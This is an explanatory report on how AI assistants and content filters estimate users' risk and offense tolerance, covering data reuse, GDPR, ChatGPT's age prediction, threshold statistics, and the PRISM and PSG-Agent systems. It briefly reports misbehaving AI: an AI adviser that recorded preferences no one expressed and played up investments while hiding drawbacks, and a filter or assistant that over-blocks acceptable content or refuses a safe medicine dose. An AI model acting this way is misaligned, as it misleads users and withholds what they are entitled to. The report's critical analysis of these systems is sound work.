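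The wording and language of a prompt can still affect the choices a model makes about risk. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues cite research in which models took more risks when a choice was described in terms of losses. They also cite a comparison in which models' lottery choices differed more from people's when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English. A developer who has tested an assistant in one language should therefore test it in others.

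These experiments measured the models' own choices, so they don't show that a cautious model is a biased interviewer. Bias would be most likely when a user's answers are vague. If Pat says "it depends", a cautious model might record that she prefers safety, much as the AI financial adviser recorded preferences that nobody had expressed. Developers can test for this by having several models score the same transcript. Showing Pat her exact words next to the assistant's interpretation would also help, because she could then correct it.

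A conversation that elicits Pat's risk tolerance should not also recommend a product. In the experiment with the AI advisers, worse choices followed discussions based on a poor profile. The cheerful adviser also emphasized the good points of investments and overlooked serious drawbacks. If an adviser like that asked Pat about her tolerance while describing a fund, it could change her view of the fund's risk and then record that changed view as a willingness to take risks.

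### Are people more honest with a machine?

People may also adjust their answers to look good. Matt may not want to seem timid, and Pat may not want a human adviser to think she is naive about money. One argument for AI interviews is that people have less reason to impress a machine.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people are more open when they think they are talking to a computer rather than a person. In 2014, the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it said they were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and tried less to manage the impression they made, than those who believed a person was controlling it. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose.

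However, that experiment compared a machine with a human, and someone filling in an online form isn't talking to a human either. A chatbot with a name and a warm manner might even make people care more about how they come across than a form would. People may also worry about who will read the transcript.

Getting honest answers is probably harder for offense than for risk. Pat has little reason to hide that she dislikes short layovers, and her main difficulty is knowing how much risk she would accept. But she may not want to tell anyone that violent videos don't bother her, or that a common joke upsets her. For questions like these, a private slider with a few examples may get a more honest answer than a conversation.

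## Can data collected for another purpose replace asking?

Forms and interviews take up Pat's time. Her assistant may already hold years of her chats, and the company that runs it may know what she buys, what she clicks on and how old she is. If these data revealed her tolerance, nobody would need to ask her.

### What would have to be true

Each kind of data indicates tolerance only under certain conditions.

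| Data | Example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Past chats and stored memories | Pat asked whether 45 minutes is enough to change planes | She was asking about her own trip and still feels the same way |
| Purchases | She has travel insurance | She chose it herself, and it didn't come with her credit card |
| Clicks | She opened several violent videos | She wanted to see them and would want more |
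| Demographic data | She is a 52-year-old woman | Most women of her age have a similar tolerance |
| A risk score from another field | Her bank rates her "cautious" | The score measures willingness, and her caution with money carries over to travel |

The last condition rules out some scores. A credit score, for example, estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. That depends heavily on their money and existing debts, so the score is closer to a measure of risk capacity than of risk tolerance.

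### How far a correlation narrows the guess

Data can be correlated with tolerance and still be of little use for predicting one person's tolerance. If the correlation is *r*, people with the same value in the data still differ in tolerance, with a spread √(1 − *r*²) times that of the whole population.

Suppose people's willingness to take risks when traveling has a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a measure from their purchase records correlates with it at 0.1. Among people with the same value on that measure, the standard deviation is still 2 × √(1 − 0.1²), or about 1.99 points.

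A risk attitude from another area of life is more useful. In the German data from Dohmen and colleagues, people's self-rated willingness to take risks in different areas, such as driving, money and health, correlated at about 0.5. Knowing someone's rating in one area therefore reduces the spread of their likely ratings in another to √(1 − 0.25), or 86.6 percent of the original. Suppose Pat is one standard deviation more cautious than average with money, and attitudes to money and travel also correlate at 0.5. She is probably cautious about travel too, but about 28 percent of people with her score would be bolder travelers than average. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure would be 46 percent, close to the 50 percent expected without knowing her score.

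### Official records and digital traces

*Models towards Risk Behavior Prediction and Analysis* (Adekunle, Riedl and Dumontier, 2023) tested how well official records predict risk attitudes. It linked the Dutch survey used by Bokern and colleagues to 66 variables, including age, sex, income, wealth, debts and pension contributions. The best model explained 12.6 percent of the variance in answers to the general risk question, but only 1.4 percent of the variance in lottery choices. On the risk question, it reduced the typical error from 1.82 points to 1.70.

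Adekunle and colleagues describe the lottery predictions as roughly 70 percent accurate because they were off by 29.0 percent on average. But guessing the average for everyone was off by 29.2 percent. They consider the predictions too weak for choosing someone's investment portfolio but acceptable for recommending pension savings. The second use is hard to defend, since a pension is also an investment and the predictions hardly distinguish one client from another.

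Researchers have found some links between digital traces and risk taking. The World Economic Forum's *Twitter can tell us a lot* (2018) describes an experiment in which people whose tweets referred to the more distant future took fewer risks in the balloon task. Most research on digital traces has instead tried to predict the Big Five personality traits. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* used two million bank records from 2,193 people, and *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of social media data.

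| Data | What researchers predicted | Correlation | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Dutch records | Lottery choices | 0.12 | 99% |
| Bank spending | Personality traits | 0.15 | 99% |
| Official Dutch records | Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.35 | 93% |
| Social media activity | Personality traits | 0.29 to 0.40 | 92% to 96% |

Risk tolerance is unlikely to be easier to predict than personality, because people's self-reports of it are somewhat less stable.

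### Invented people

A language model can read a person's whole profile and guess how they would answer. Several tests of this ability use invented people, so the guesses can't be compared with real answers.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had two small models classify 400 invented personas as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investors. Llama classified 44 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women as risk-loving, while OLMo classified 66 percent of the men and 4.5 percent of the women that way. Liu and colleagues consider this difference reasonable because earlier research found women more cautious on average.

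The direction of the gap between men and women may be right, but its size is implausible. Suppose sex alone accounted for everything that the 66 Dutch variables explained about self-rated willingness to take risks, and that risk tolerance followed a bell curve among both men and women. If 44 percent of men were risk-loving, 12 to 18 percent of women would be too, depending on how much noise the answers contain. The models' answers may also reflect the jobs and hobbies in the profiles, which another model had invented. When Llama and OLMo had to choose between lotteries as each persona would, the differences between men and women almost disappeared. The same models can therefore exaggerate a group difference in one task and miss it in another.

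*Investor risk profiles of large language models (2026)* found a similar pattern for age. GPT's average risk score fell from about 30 when researchers told it to act as someone in their twenties to about 20 when they told it to act as someone in their fifties. That drop is about as large as the difference between telling models to be risk-neutral and risk-averse.

### Real people

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) predicted the financial risk tolerance of 2,000 people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. On weighted F1, where 1 means every prediction is right, a small language model scored 0.53 when given seven demographic facts about each person, and 0.60 when also given their answers to about 175 other survey questions. For comparison, if 70 percent of people gave the same answer, guessing that answer for everyone would score 0.58.

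The model also made people seem more willing to take risks than they were. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences? (2025)* compared two other models with survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and found the models more cautious than the participants. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why such predictions can look better than they are. Suppose the average answer to a question is 5 and Pat answers 3. Guessing 5 for everyone will be fairly close for most people, so a model can seem accurate without predicting anything specific to Pat. To set a personal threshold for Pat, the model has to predict the difference of −2. Across four data sets, language models explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variance in these differences. Guessing the average beat the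 models on ordinary accuracy scores in all four.

Noise accounts for only part of the failure. In one data set, about 2,000 Americans answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. About 61 percent of the variance in how their answers differed from the average was stable. Of that, about 6 percentage points came from people's general tendency to answer high or low, and 55 from how they felt about the particular question. The language model captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, although its profiles drew on hundreds of other answers. People's earlier answers to the same questions captured 58 percent of it.

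More detailed profiles and newer models improved predictions only slightly. In another data set, demographic facts explained 2.2 percent of the variance and full survey records explained 4.4 percent, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. A simple statistical model explained 9 percent because Ahn and colleagues trained it on other people's answers to the question it was meant to predict. A developer could train a similar model to predict tolerance, but would first have to ask many users about it.

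Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, are more optimistic about reusing data. They used the German panel survey behind Dohmen and colleagues' results to imitate individuals, though the survey was not designed for this. Their models' predictions correlated with people's real answers at 0.25 to 0.36 when the models had only demographic facts, and at up to 0.59 when they had all the available answers. They conclude that companies can build useful models of individual customers from data they already hold.

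That may be true for many commercial questions. But only about 4 percent of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while many were about topics like housing, income and migration. It is easier to guess one fact about someone's home from others than to guess how much risk they will accept. The models also had more than 700 survey answers per person, far more than most companies have, and most purchase records are less informative than survey answers.

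### Mistakes that reuse adds

Old data may describe a person who has changed. A stored memory that Pat doesn't mind a night at the airport may date from before she had children. Sometimes many people change at once. If the Italian bank had relied in 2009 on its clients' answers from 2007, it would have missed how much more cautious they had become.

Shared accounts combine data from more than one person. If Pat accepts risks of up to 0.3, her husband accepts risks of up to 0.7, and they book through one account, a system might infer a threshold of 0.5, which is too high for Pat and too low for her husband.

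People also look things up for reasons that have nothing to do with taste. A nurse may search for information about overdoses, a novelist about poisons, and a historian about Nazi propaganda. A content filter that treats these searches as signs of high offense tolerance may fill their feeds with material they only want to see at work.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes in real chats. They showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own histories. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the model treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had made a single request, which the model described as a pattern of behavior. Participants rated 77 percent of the inferences as accurate and about 10 percent as both inaccurate and uncomfortable.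 The accuracy figure may be too high, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves.

Guessing a user's tolerance from group averages causes more persistent errors than a noisy questionnaire does. If a system assumes that older women are cautious, it will underestimate how much risk every bold older woman will accept, and collecting more demographic data about her may only strengthen the mistake. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* found that models imitating real people exaggerated group differences. For example, conservatives supported price regulation less than others did, but the models overstated the difference. A noisy questionnaire makes errors in both directions, and the user can answer it again.

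### Age prediction in ChatGPT

AI companies already set content limits by inference. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI announced in January that ChatGPT would start predicting which users are under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI began moving every user it detects as under 18 to a teen version.

IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) describes ChatGPT's age-detection system as of October. The system uses the topics a user often discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and how often they use it, and how long they have had the account. It can classify someone as a teenager even if they have given an adult's date of birth. The teen version shows less violence, gore, and sexual or romantic role-play, and less content that promotes unhealthy eating or body shaming.

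ChatGPT's age-detection system has misclassified both minors and adults. The Decoder and Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, report that it classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure dates from early 2026, and the system may have improved since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up in the teen version.

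Even a low error rate among adults can affect many people, because there are more adults than teenagers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors. The system detects 88 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 adults, or 5 percent. About a third of the users in the teen version would then be adults.

If ChatGPT mistakenly places an adult's account in the teen version, the user can correct this by sending a selfie or an identity document to a verification company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a new prediction can also move an adult's account to the teen version later, and that the user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

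Tolerance would be harder to predict and correct than age, because a document can prove Pat's age but none shows how much violence she can stand. Her age doesn't show it either, since some 17-year-olds can watch horror films that many adults find unbearable. The teen version protects teenagers as a group without estimating what each one would accept.

### What data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts reuse through a principle called purpose limitation. Under Article 5, companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. If the company has neither the person's consent nor a law that permits the new use, Article 6(4) lists what it must consider:

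- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data are
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

The company must also tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it. A travel site that used Pat's past bookings to suggest layovers would have a good argument that the two purposes are compatible. That argument would be much weaker for an assistant that used her questions about a diagnosis to decide how much violence to show her.

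Estimating Pat's tolerance also counts as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences or behavior. Profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis for it. If that basis is the company's legitimate interests, Pat has a right to object.

Article 22 is stricter about decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing a layover or hiding an insult probably doesn't qualify, but refusing a loan does. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company that passes on risk scores may therefore be responsible for what others do with them. In another case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025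 that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to process such data. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that this protection covers information that reveals such facts indirectly. This matters for estimating risk tolerance because information about many risky behaviors is also sensitive. *Identifying Substance Use and High-Risk Sexual Behavior* found that text and location data from phones were highly informative about whether young people from sexual and gender minorities used methamphetamine. A system meant only to estimate how cautious they were could end up storing evidence of drug use.

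Regulators have applied purpose limitation to age checks too. In February 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that age checks should not give companies more ways to profile or track people. By that standard, a company should not reuse data from an age check to estimate how much offensive content a user will accept.

The law allows some reuse of data. In May 2025, a court in Cologne declined to stop Meta from training AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. But training a general model affects the people who wrote the posts less directly than scoring each person would. In December 2025, Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize content and ads, though it initially left out the EU, Britain and South Korea.

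### Sparing users the questions

Inference could save users a lot of work. A sensitivity profile may need thresholds for a dozen kinds of content, and asking about each with examples would take time and expose Pat to posts she wants to avoid. Many people also seem to accept inference in principle. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment were more curious than upset, and on average rated their comfort with the inferences 4.0 out of 5.

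The main objection is that users can't correct inferences they can't see. Once participants saw the inferences, some wanted to fix mistakes. "I only asked you one time," one said. Others wanted to keep an accurate inference but limit who could use it. Participants' comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when another company's tool used it to act for them. A travel assistant that bought Pat's profile from a chatbot company would fall into the last category.

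Errors that users can't see also tend to last, especially in content filters. If a filter sets Pat's threshold too low, it hides posts she would have accepted, and she may never notice they are missing. She can complain about a threshold set too high, because she sees the offensive posts it lets through.

A developer can still use existing data to make asking quicker. If Pat's bookings suggest caution, her assistant could start with a sample connection near her likely threshold instead of a random one, without telling her its guess. Once she has answered, her answer should replace the guess, since people's earlier answers to a question predict their later answers to it far better than a profile does. If the assistant has to act before she answers, it can show the inferred threshold and the data behind it in her settings, where she can change the threshold. But it should not pre-fill her answer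 with a guess, for the reasons behind ESMA's rule on pre-filled forms.

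## How should a threshold be set from a few noisy answers?

A direct answer is better evidence than a guess from old data, but it still contains error. If Matt rates his willingness to take risks at 8 out of 10 and his assistant copies the 8 into its settings, it may mistake the effect of a good mood or a hasty tap for a lasting preference. Methods from psychological testing can correct for some of this error, but the developer still has to make important choices.

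We assume that answers to the question have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.4, and that both true tolerance and error follow bell curves. The mean and standard deviation are close to real ones. SOEP's *Risk Aversion*, a documentation page for the German panel survey that Dohmen and colleagues used, gives a mean of 4.42 and a standard deviation of 2.38 for 2004, and 4.84 and 2.61 for 2020. For reliability, we use the 0.61 that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated for self-reported willingness to take risks. It fits the German data, in which 607 people's first answers correlated at 0.60 with their answers 30 to 49 days later.

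### Moving the answer toward the average

People with a true tolerance of 7 are more common than people with a true tolerance of 9. An answer of 8 is therefore more likely to come from someone a little less bold who answered too high than from someone bolder who answered too low. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving the answer toward the population average, and it moves noisy answers further:

estimate = mean + reliability × (answer − mean) = 4.5 + 0.61 × (8 − 4.5) ≈ 6.6

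With a perfectly reliable question the estimate would stay at 8, and with a worthless one it would fall to 4.5. The true tolerance of people who answer 8 still varies around 6.6, with a standard deviation of

2.4 × √(0.61 × 0.39) ≈ 1.17

A 95 percent range therefore runs from about 4.3 to 8.9. After one answer, Matt could be slightly more cautious than average or one of the assistant's boldest users. The reliability is also uncertain. Bagaïni and colleagues give a range of 0.52 to 0.70, which would put Matt's estimate between 6.3 and 7.0.

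Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to shrink scores toward the mean or use them unadjusted. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) explains that shrinkage is more accurate on average but less accurate for people whose true scores are extreme. With the figures assumed here, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 1.5 points to 1.2, but it does worse for the roughly one person in ten whose true tolerance is more than about 3 points from the mean. Someone with a true tolerance of 9 would get an average estimate of 7.2.

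Those people have the most to gain from a personal threshold. Shrinkage is also riskier for the cautious ones, because a user who answers 0 gets an estimate of 1.8 and the assistant then takes more risk than she asked for.

The result also depends on whose average the developer uses. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* (Schmukle, 2025) recommends using the average of a person's own group when the tester knows it, such as patients diagnosed with depression. Dohmen and colleagues estimate that women rate their willingness to take risks about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than men. If the assistant used separate averages for men and women, a woman who answered 8 would get an estimate about 0.2 points lower than a man who gave the same answer. This would improve accuracy only slightly, and it would mean treating two people differently because of their sex.

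The case for using a recent average is stronger. In the German survey, the mean was 3.74 in 2009 and 4.99 in 2019. An answer of 8 would shrink to 6.3 using the 2009 mean and to 6.8 using the 2019 mean.

### How many answers are enough?

Asking more questions reduces the need for shrinkage. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* equally good measures with independent errors:

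combined reliability = *n* × *rel* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *rel*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of measures needed to reach a target:

*n* = *target* × (1 − *rel*) / (*rel* × (1 − *target*))

To reach a combined reliability of 0.9, the assistant needs about 6 questions if each has a reliability of 0.61. It needs 27 lottery tasks, which each have a reliability of 0.25. Because these reliability figures are uncertain, the real numbers could be 4 to 9 questions or 18 to 44 lottery tasks.

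If Matt's answers to six such questions averaged 8, his estimate would be 7.7, with a 95 percent range from 6.5 to 8.8. Three questions give a reliability of 0.82, and three more raise it only to 0.90.

These gains depend on the errors being independent. If the assistant asks the same question six times in a row, Matt will remember his first answer and repeat it. His answers will agree perfectly, but the assistant will have learned nothing after the first. It would do better to ask about different trips, some weeks apart.

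More answers also won't help if the assistant asks the wrong question. By the earlier correction of the meta-analysis, scores on lottery tasks and self-reported willingness would correlate at only about 0.38 even without noise. A score from 27 tasks would therefore account for about 13 percent of the variation in people's true answers to the willingness question, while asking that question once accounts for 61 percent. If neither measure is closely related to how people book flights, repeating both won't tell the assistant how much time Matt wants between planes.

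### When one error costs more than the other

An estimate of 6.6 is the best setting only if errors in both directions are equally bad. If the assistant overestimates how much risk Matt will accept, he may miss a flight, whereas underestimating it makes him spend more time at the airport.

Suppose each point by which the setting is too high costs *h*, and each point by which it is too low costs *l*. Now imagine raising the setting by a tiny amount. If Matt's true tolerance is below the setting, the error grows and the cost rises in proportion to *h*. If his tolerance is above the setting, the error shrinks and the cost falls in proportion to *l*. The assistant should keep raising the setting until the two effects balance:

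*h* × P(tolerance below setting) = *l* × P(tolerance above setting)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the best setting is the point where

P(tolerance below setting) = *l* / (*h* + *l*)

If setting the threshold too high is four times as bad as setting it too low, this probability is 1/5. The assistant should then choose the 20th percentile of its estimate, which is about 5.65, or 0.84 standard deviations below the middle. The table gives the settings for other ratios.

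| Cost per point, too high to too low | Percentile | Setting after one answer of 8 | Setting after six answers averaging 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 6.64 | 7.66 |
| 2 to 1 | 33rd | 6.13 | 7.41 |
| 4 to 1 | 20th | 5.65 | 7.17 |
| 9 to 1 | 10th | 5.13 | 6.92 |
| 19 to 1 | 5th | 4.71 | 6.71 |

Changing the ratio from 1 to 19 lowers Matt's setting by almost two points after one answer and by about one point after six. Whoever chooses the ratio therefore has more influence over Matt's setting when the measurement is poor.

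The rule counts a two-point error as twice as bad as a one-point error. If harm grows faster than the size of the error, as it may when an agent handles someone's savings, the setting should be even lower.

### Who chooses the ratio?

Matt has a strong claim to choose the ratio, because he is the one who would miss the flight or wait in the airport. The assistant could ask how many extra hours of waiting he would accept to avoid one missed connection. But the ratio should cover only the harm of misjudging him, and his answer would also partly reflect his risk tolerance. A cautious person would name a large number, and the assistant would count that caution twice, once in the estimate and once in the ratio.

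Developers know more about how frequent and serious errors are, but they have their own interests. A travel company may get angry calls about missed flights but none about wasted hours, so it has a reason to choose a high ratio. A social media company that earns money from the time people spend on its site may have a reason to choose a low ratio for its content filter.

The two models of an agent that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe suggest that a proxy for Matt should use his ratio, while the developer of an off-the-shelf tool can choose one and tell users what it is. Clatterbuck and colleagues favor limits on users' choices partly because a reckless agent can expose its developer to legal and moral liability. If other people would bear the harm, Matt's ratio shouldn't determine the threshold under either model, and the system may need a fixed limit.

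The ratio should also depend on how easily the user can notice and correct a mistake. If Matt waits three hours at the airport, he has wasted an hour or so and can tell the assistant that the wait was too long, whereas the opposite mistake could make him miss his flight. This is a reason for a travel assistant to start on the cautious side.

The case for caution is weaker for a content filter than for a travel assistant, because Pat notices when the filter is too loose but not when it is too strict. The exception is when a single exposure could do lasting harm.

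It would make sense for the developer to set a default ratio for each kind of decision, publish it, and let users change it where only they bear the consequences. Most people won't want to choose between "4 to 1" and "9 to 1", but they could choose between sample itineraries based on those ratios.

### What a filter learns from 17 ratings

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a content filter built from several language-model agents and meant to learn personal thresholds from users' reactions. Each user has ten thresholds, one for each kind of content, such as insults, dehumanization or violence. New users start with the population median. When a comment arrives, one agent chooses up to three "experts" (a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist, all played by the same small model) to assess it. Another agent combines their views and decides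 whether to show or hide the comment.

If the user flags a comment, PRISM lowers her threshold for every kind of content on which the comment scored below that threshold. If she doesn't flag it, PRISM raises her threshold wherever the comment scored more than 0.1 above it. In both cases the new threshold is

new threshold = (1 − *α*) × old threshold + *α* × severity score

The learning rate *α* is about 0.3 for a new user and falls to 0.1 after 100 comments.

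Suppose all of Pat's thresholds start at 0.5, and the first comment she flags scores 0.9 for violence and 0.2 for insult. Her threshold for violence doesn't change, because the comment was already above it. Her threshold for insults drops to 0.41, although she may have objected only to the violence. If she then flagged a run of purely violent comments, the filter would become steadily stricter about insults. The agents that make the final decision may compensate for this, but her profile would still be wrong. Asking Pat which aspect of a comment bothered her would prevent the mistake.

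PRISM also treats silence as a sign of tolerance. This was reasonable in the experiment, because the data came from raters who had judged every comment. On a real feed, Pat may have scrolled past a comment without judging it. Once the filter is working, it can also keep her thresholds too low, because they rise only when she sees comments that score above them, and the filter hides many of those.

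PRISM's confidence in a user's profile is the number of comments the user has flagged or seen, divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1. As confidence rises, PRISM relies less on population norms. This resembles shrinkage, except that shrinkage depends on how reliable the answers are, and PRISM only counts them. Its confidence therefore rises as quickly for a user who flags comments at random as for one who always flags the same kind. Repeating a few comments would help PRISM tell these users apart.

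Even PRISM's weights, which are supposed to reflect what matters most to each user, depend on how much severity varied among the comments she saw, not on her choices. Pat and Matt would get the same weights from the same 50 comments even if Pat flagged every insult and Matt flagged none.

Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,702 ratings by 100 raters from the Measuring Hate Speech data. They report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for unwanted and acceptable comments. PRISM scored 81.5, compared with 61.8 for a universal filter and 74.5 for a simpler personalized one that made a single call to the same model. BERTweet, a published classifier that doesn't adjust for the user, scored 80.5.

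The comparison with BERTweet is weak evidence because Gajewska and colleagues took BERTweet's score from another paper instead of running the model on the same ratings. A one-point difference could easily come from using different tests.

The lead over the universal filter is probably overstated. The 1,702 test ratings come to about 17 per profile, which is about as many as each rater would have given in total, since the researchers had selected raters who gave between 10 and 25. The paper describes no separate ratings for building the profiles in this comparison, so the researchers probably used the same ratings to build the profiles and to test them. A profile with ten thresholds and only 17 ratings behind it can easily fit accidents in a person's answers that won't recur.

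Another of their experiments avoids this problem by building each profile from a rater's first few ratings and testing it on the rest. Both personalized filters beat the universal one after only two ratings, which is better evidence that they work on new comments. But two ratings provide little information about a rater's taste, so some of the gain must come from the universal filter being weak.

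PRISM also erred mostly by flagging too much. It missed only 2 of 752 comments that raters considered hateful, but wrongly flagged 311 of the 950 they considered acceptable, or about a third. Gajewska and colleagues defend this by arguing that unwanted exposure usually does more psychological harm than overcautious filtering. That may be right for someone who has faced harassment, but losing a third of the acceptable comments could make the filter useless to someone who mainly wants to follow a heated debate. PRISM has personal thresholds, but its designers decided for all users which kind of error is worse.

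They also worry that training a filter burdens the people it should protect with reading and labeling toxic comments. They suggest that users could instead subscribe to profiles that trusted civil society organizations maintain.

### Five broad classes

Choosing from ready-made profiles also has advantages for agents. Clatterbuck and colleagues would sort users into five classes by their answer to one question about general willingness to take risks. They argue that detailed models of a person tend to overfit noisy data, fitting errors as if they were preferences. Ten thresholds based on 17 ratings are likely to have this problem.

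Broad classes reduce this danger because the system has fewer settings to learn, but they don't make the answer more reliable. Matt's 8 puts him in the class for answers of 7 and 8, whose agent gets him to the airport two hours before an international flight. If the boundaries between classes refer to true tolerance, there is only a 49 percent chance that he belongs there. There is a 45 percent chance that he belongs in the default class, whose agent allows three hours, and a 6 percent chance that he belongs in the boldest class, whose agent allows one. The chance of being in the right class is 79 percent for a person who answers 5 but only 14 percent for a person who answers 9.

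Applying the four-to-one rule changes the class for many answers:

| Answer | Arrival before the flight, by answer alone | Arrival under the four-to-one rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 2 or 3 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 5 or 6 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 7 or 8 | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 10 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

Matt moves to the default class and gets the same agent as someone who answered 5. He would move there even if being one class too bold were only about 1.2 times as bad as being one class too cautious. If he averaged 8 over three equally good questions, the four-to-one rule would put him back in the two-hour class.

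Nobody reaches the boldest class under this rule, partly because of shrinkage. An answer of 10 shrinks to 7.9 and an answer of 0 shrinks to 1.8, so both extreme classes would be empty even without the rule. Schmukle warns that shrunken scores lie on a narrower scale than the original answers, and suggests stretching them back using the square root of the reliability. That would give Matt 4.5 + √0.61 × 3.5, or about 7.2, and return him to the two-hour class.

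Whether 6.6 or 7.2 is the right number depends on what the class boundaries mean. If the boldest class is for people with a true tolerance above 8.5, it should be nearly empty. If it is for the boldest few percent of users, the developer needs the stretched scores. A more practical solution is to ask many people who gave each answer how early they like to arrive. The average arrival time for those who answered 8 already allows for noise, so the developer doesn't need to shrink their scores. Clatterbuck and colleagues list arrival times only as examples, so a developer would need such data anyway.

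Under their proposal, the agent can keep learning after the first classification by watching what Matt books and asking whether a wait was "too long, too short, or just right". If his behavior clearly contradicts his answer, it can move him to another class. Suppose Matt arrives three hours early and says the wait was too long, and that 70 percent of people in the two boldest classes would say this but only 20 percent of everyone else. The chance that he belongs in the default class or a more cautious one then falls from 45 percent to 19 percent, just low enough for the four-to-one rule to give him the two-hour agent. The assistant could wait for a second "too long", which would lower the chance to 6 percent, in case his first complaint was about a dull terminal rather than the length of the wait.

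Clatterbuck and colleagues would confine this learning to one area of life. What the travel agent learns about Matt would not change how another agent invests his money. This loses some information, since people's ratings for different areas correlate at about 0.5. But it also keeps the travel agent's mistakes from spreading to other areas, and it fits Dohmen and colleagues' finding that questions about an area predict behavior in that area best.

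The same reasoning counts against using one general question to choose the first class in every domain. In the German survey in 2004, people rated their general willingness to take risks at 4.42 on average, but their willingness to take financial risks at 2.41. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two ratings, the best guess for the financial rating of someone who answers 8 in general is about 4. An investment agent that used the general answer would place Matt among the bold users, although his answer about money would probably put him in the default class. Asking him about money would take one more question, and that answer would need correction too, because the financial question had a retest correlation of 0.48 in a sample of 120 people. If Matt answered 8 to it as well, the corrected estimate would be about 5.1.

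## Which safeguards can be adapted to the user, and which should stay fixed?

An assistant can't decide which safeguards to change from an estimate of Matt's tolerance alone, even an accurate one. The choice also depends on the purpose of the change, and people use "personalized safety" to mean three different things. If Pat takes a blood thinner, an assistant might warn her about a painkiller that is safe for most adults. If she dislikes gore, it might leave violent films out of its suggestions. If Matt says he can accept losing a file occasionally, it might stop asking him before it deletes one.

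| Kind of personalized safety | What the system has to estimate | If it adapts when it shouldn't | If it fails to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a vulnerable user more | Her risk capacity | She gets needless warnings or refusals | She gets the same protection as everyone else |
| Hiding content a user dislikes | Her offense tolerance | She misses posts she would have accepted | She sees what everyone else sees |
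| Relaxing a safeguard because a user accepts the risk | His risk tolerance | He loses a protection he wanted | He answers questions he finds unnecessary |

Measurement error is most dangerous when a system relaxes a safeguard. If the assistant doesn't realize that Pat takes a blood thinner, she is no worse off than with an assistant that treats everyone alike. But if it overestimates Matt's tolerance, it removes a check he would otherwise have had. With the figures used earlier for the travel assistant, 45 percent of people who answer 8 out of 10 belong in a more cautious class than their answer suggests. That error rate may be acceptable for airport arrival times, but it is too high for deciding whose files an agent can delete without asking. People also have a motive to exaggerate their tolerance when doing so unlocks something, whereas few would gain by pretending to hate gore.

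Adding protection can also do harm. An assistant that wrongly classifies Pat as at risk of suicide may refuse to tell her the safe dose of a medicine. A content filter can add protection and relax it at the same time, for example by hiding more insults than the default but fewer swear words. Pat thinks of both settings as matters of taste, but the one for swear words still relaxes a safeguard.

### A guardrail that reads the user's profile

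*PSG-Agent*, the safety layer that computes risk from a user profile, can make an assistant stricter or more permissive. One language-model agent reads the user's chat history and records facts such as age, health, profession and personality. A second agent uses this profile to score the request's risk from 0 to 100. It allows the request, allows it with restrictions, refuses it but suggests an alternative, or refuses it outright. Other agents check the assistant's plan, limit its tools and edit the final reply.

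To test the system, its developers wrote 132 cases in which a small change to the user's profile should change the decision. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, expanded these to about 2,900 cases and wrote a chat history for each invented user. Four AI safety researchers checked 200 cases and rated the correct answer as high quality in 172. The developers compared the system with others, including Llama Guard 3, a filter for fixed categories of harmful content, and AGrail, which writes safety rules for each task.

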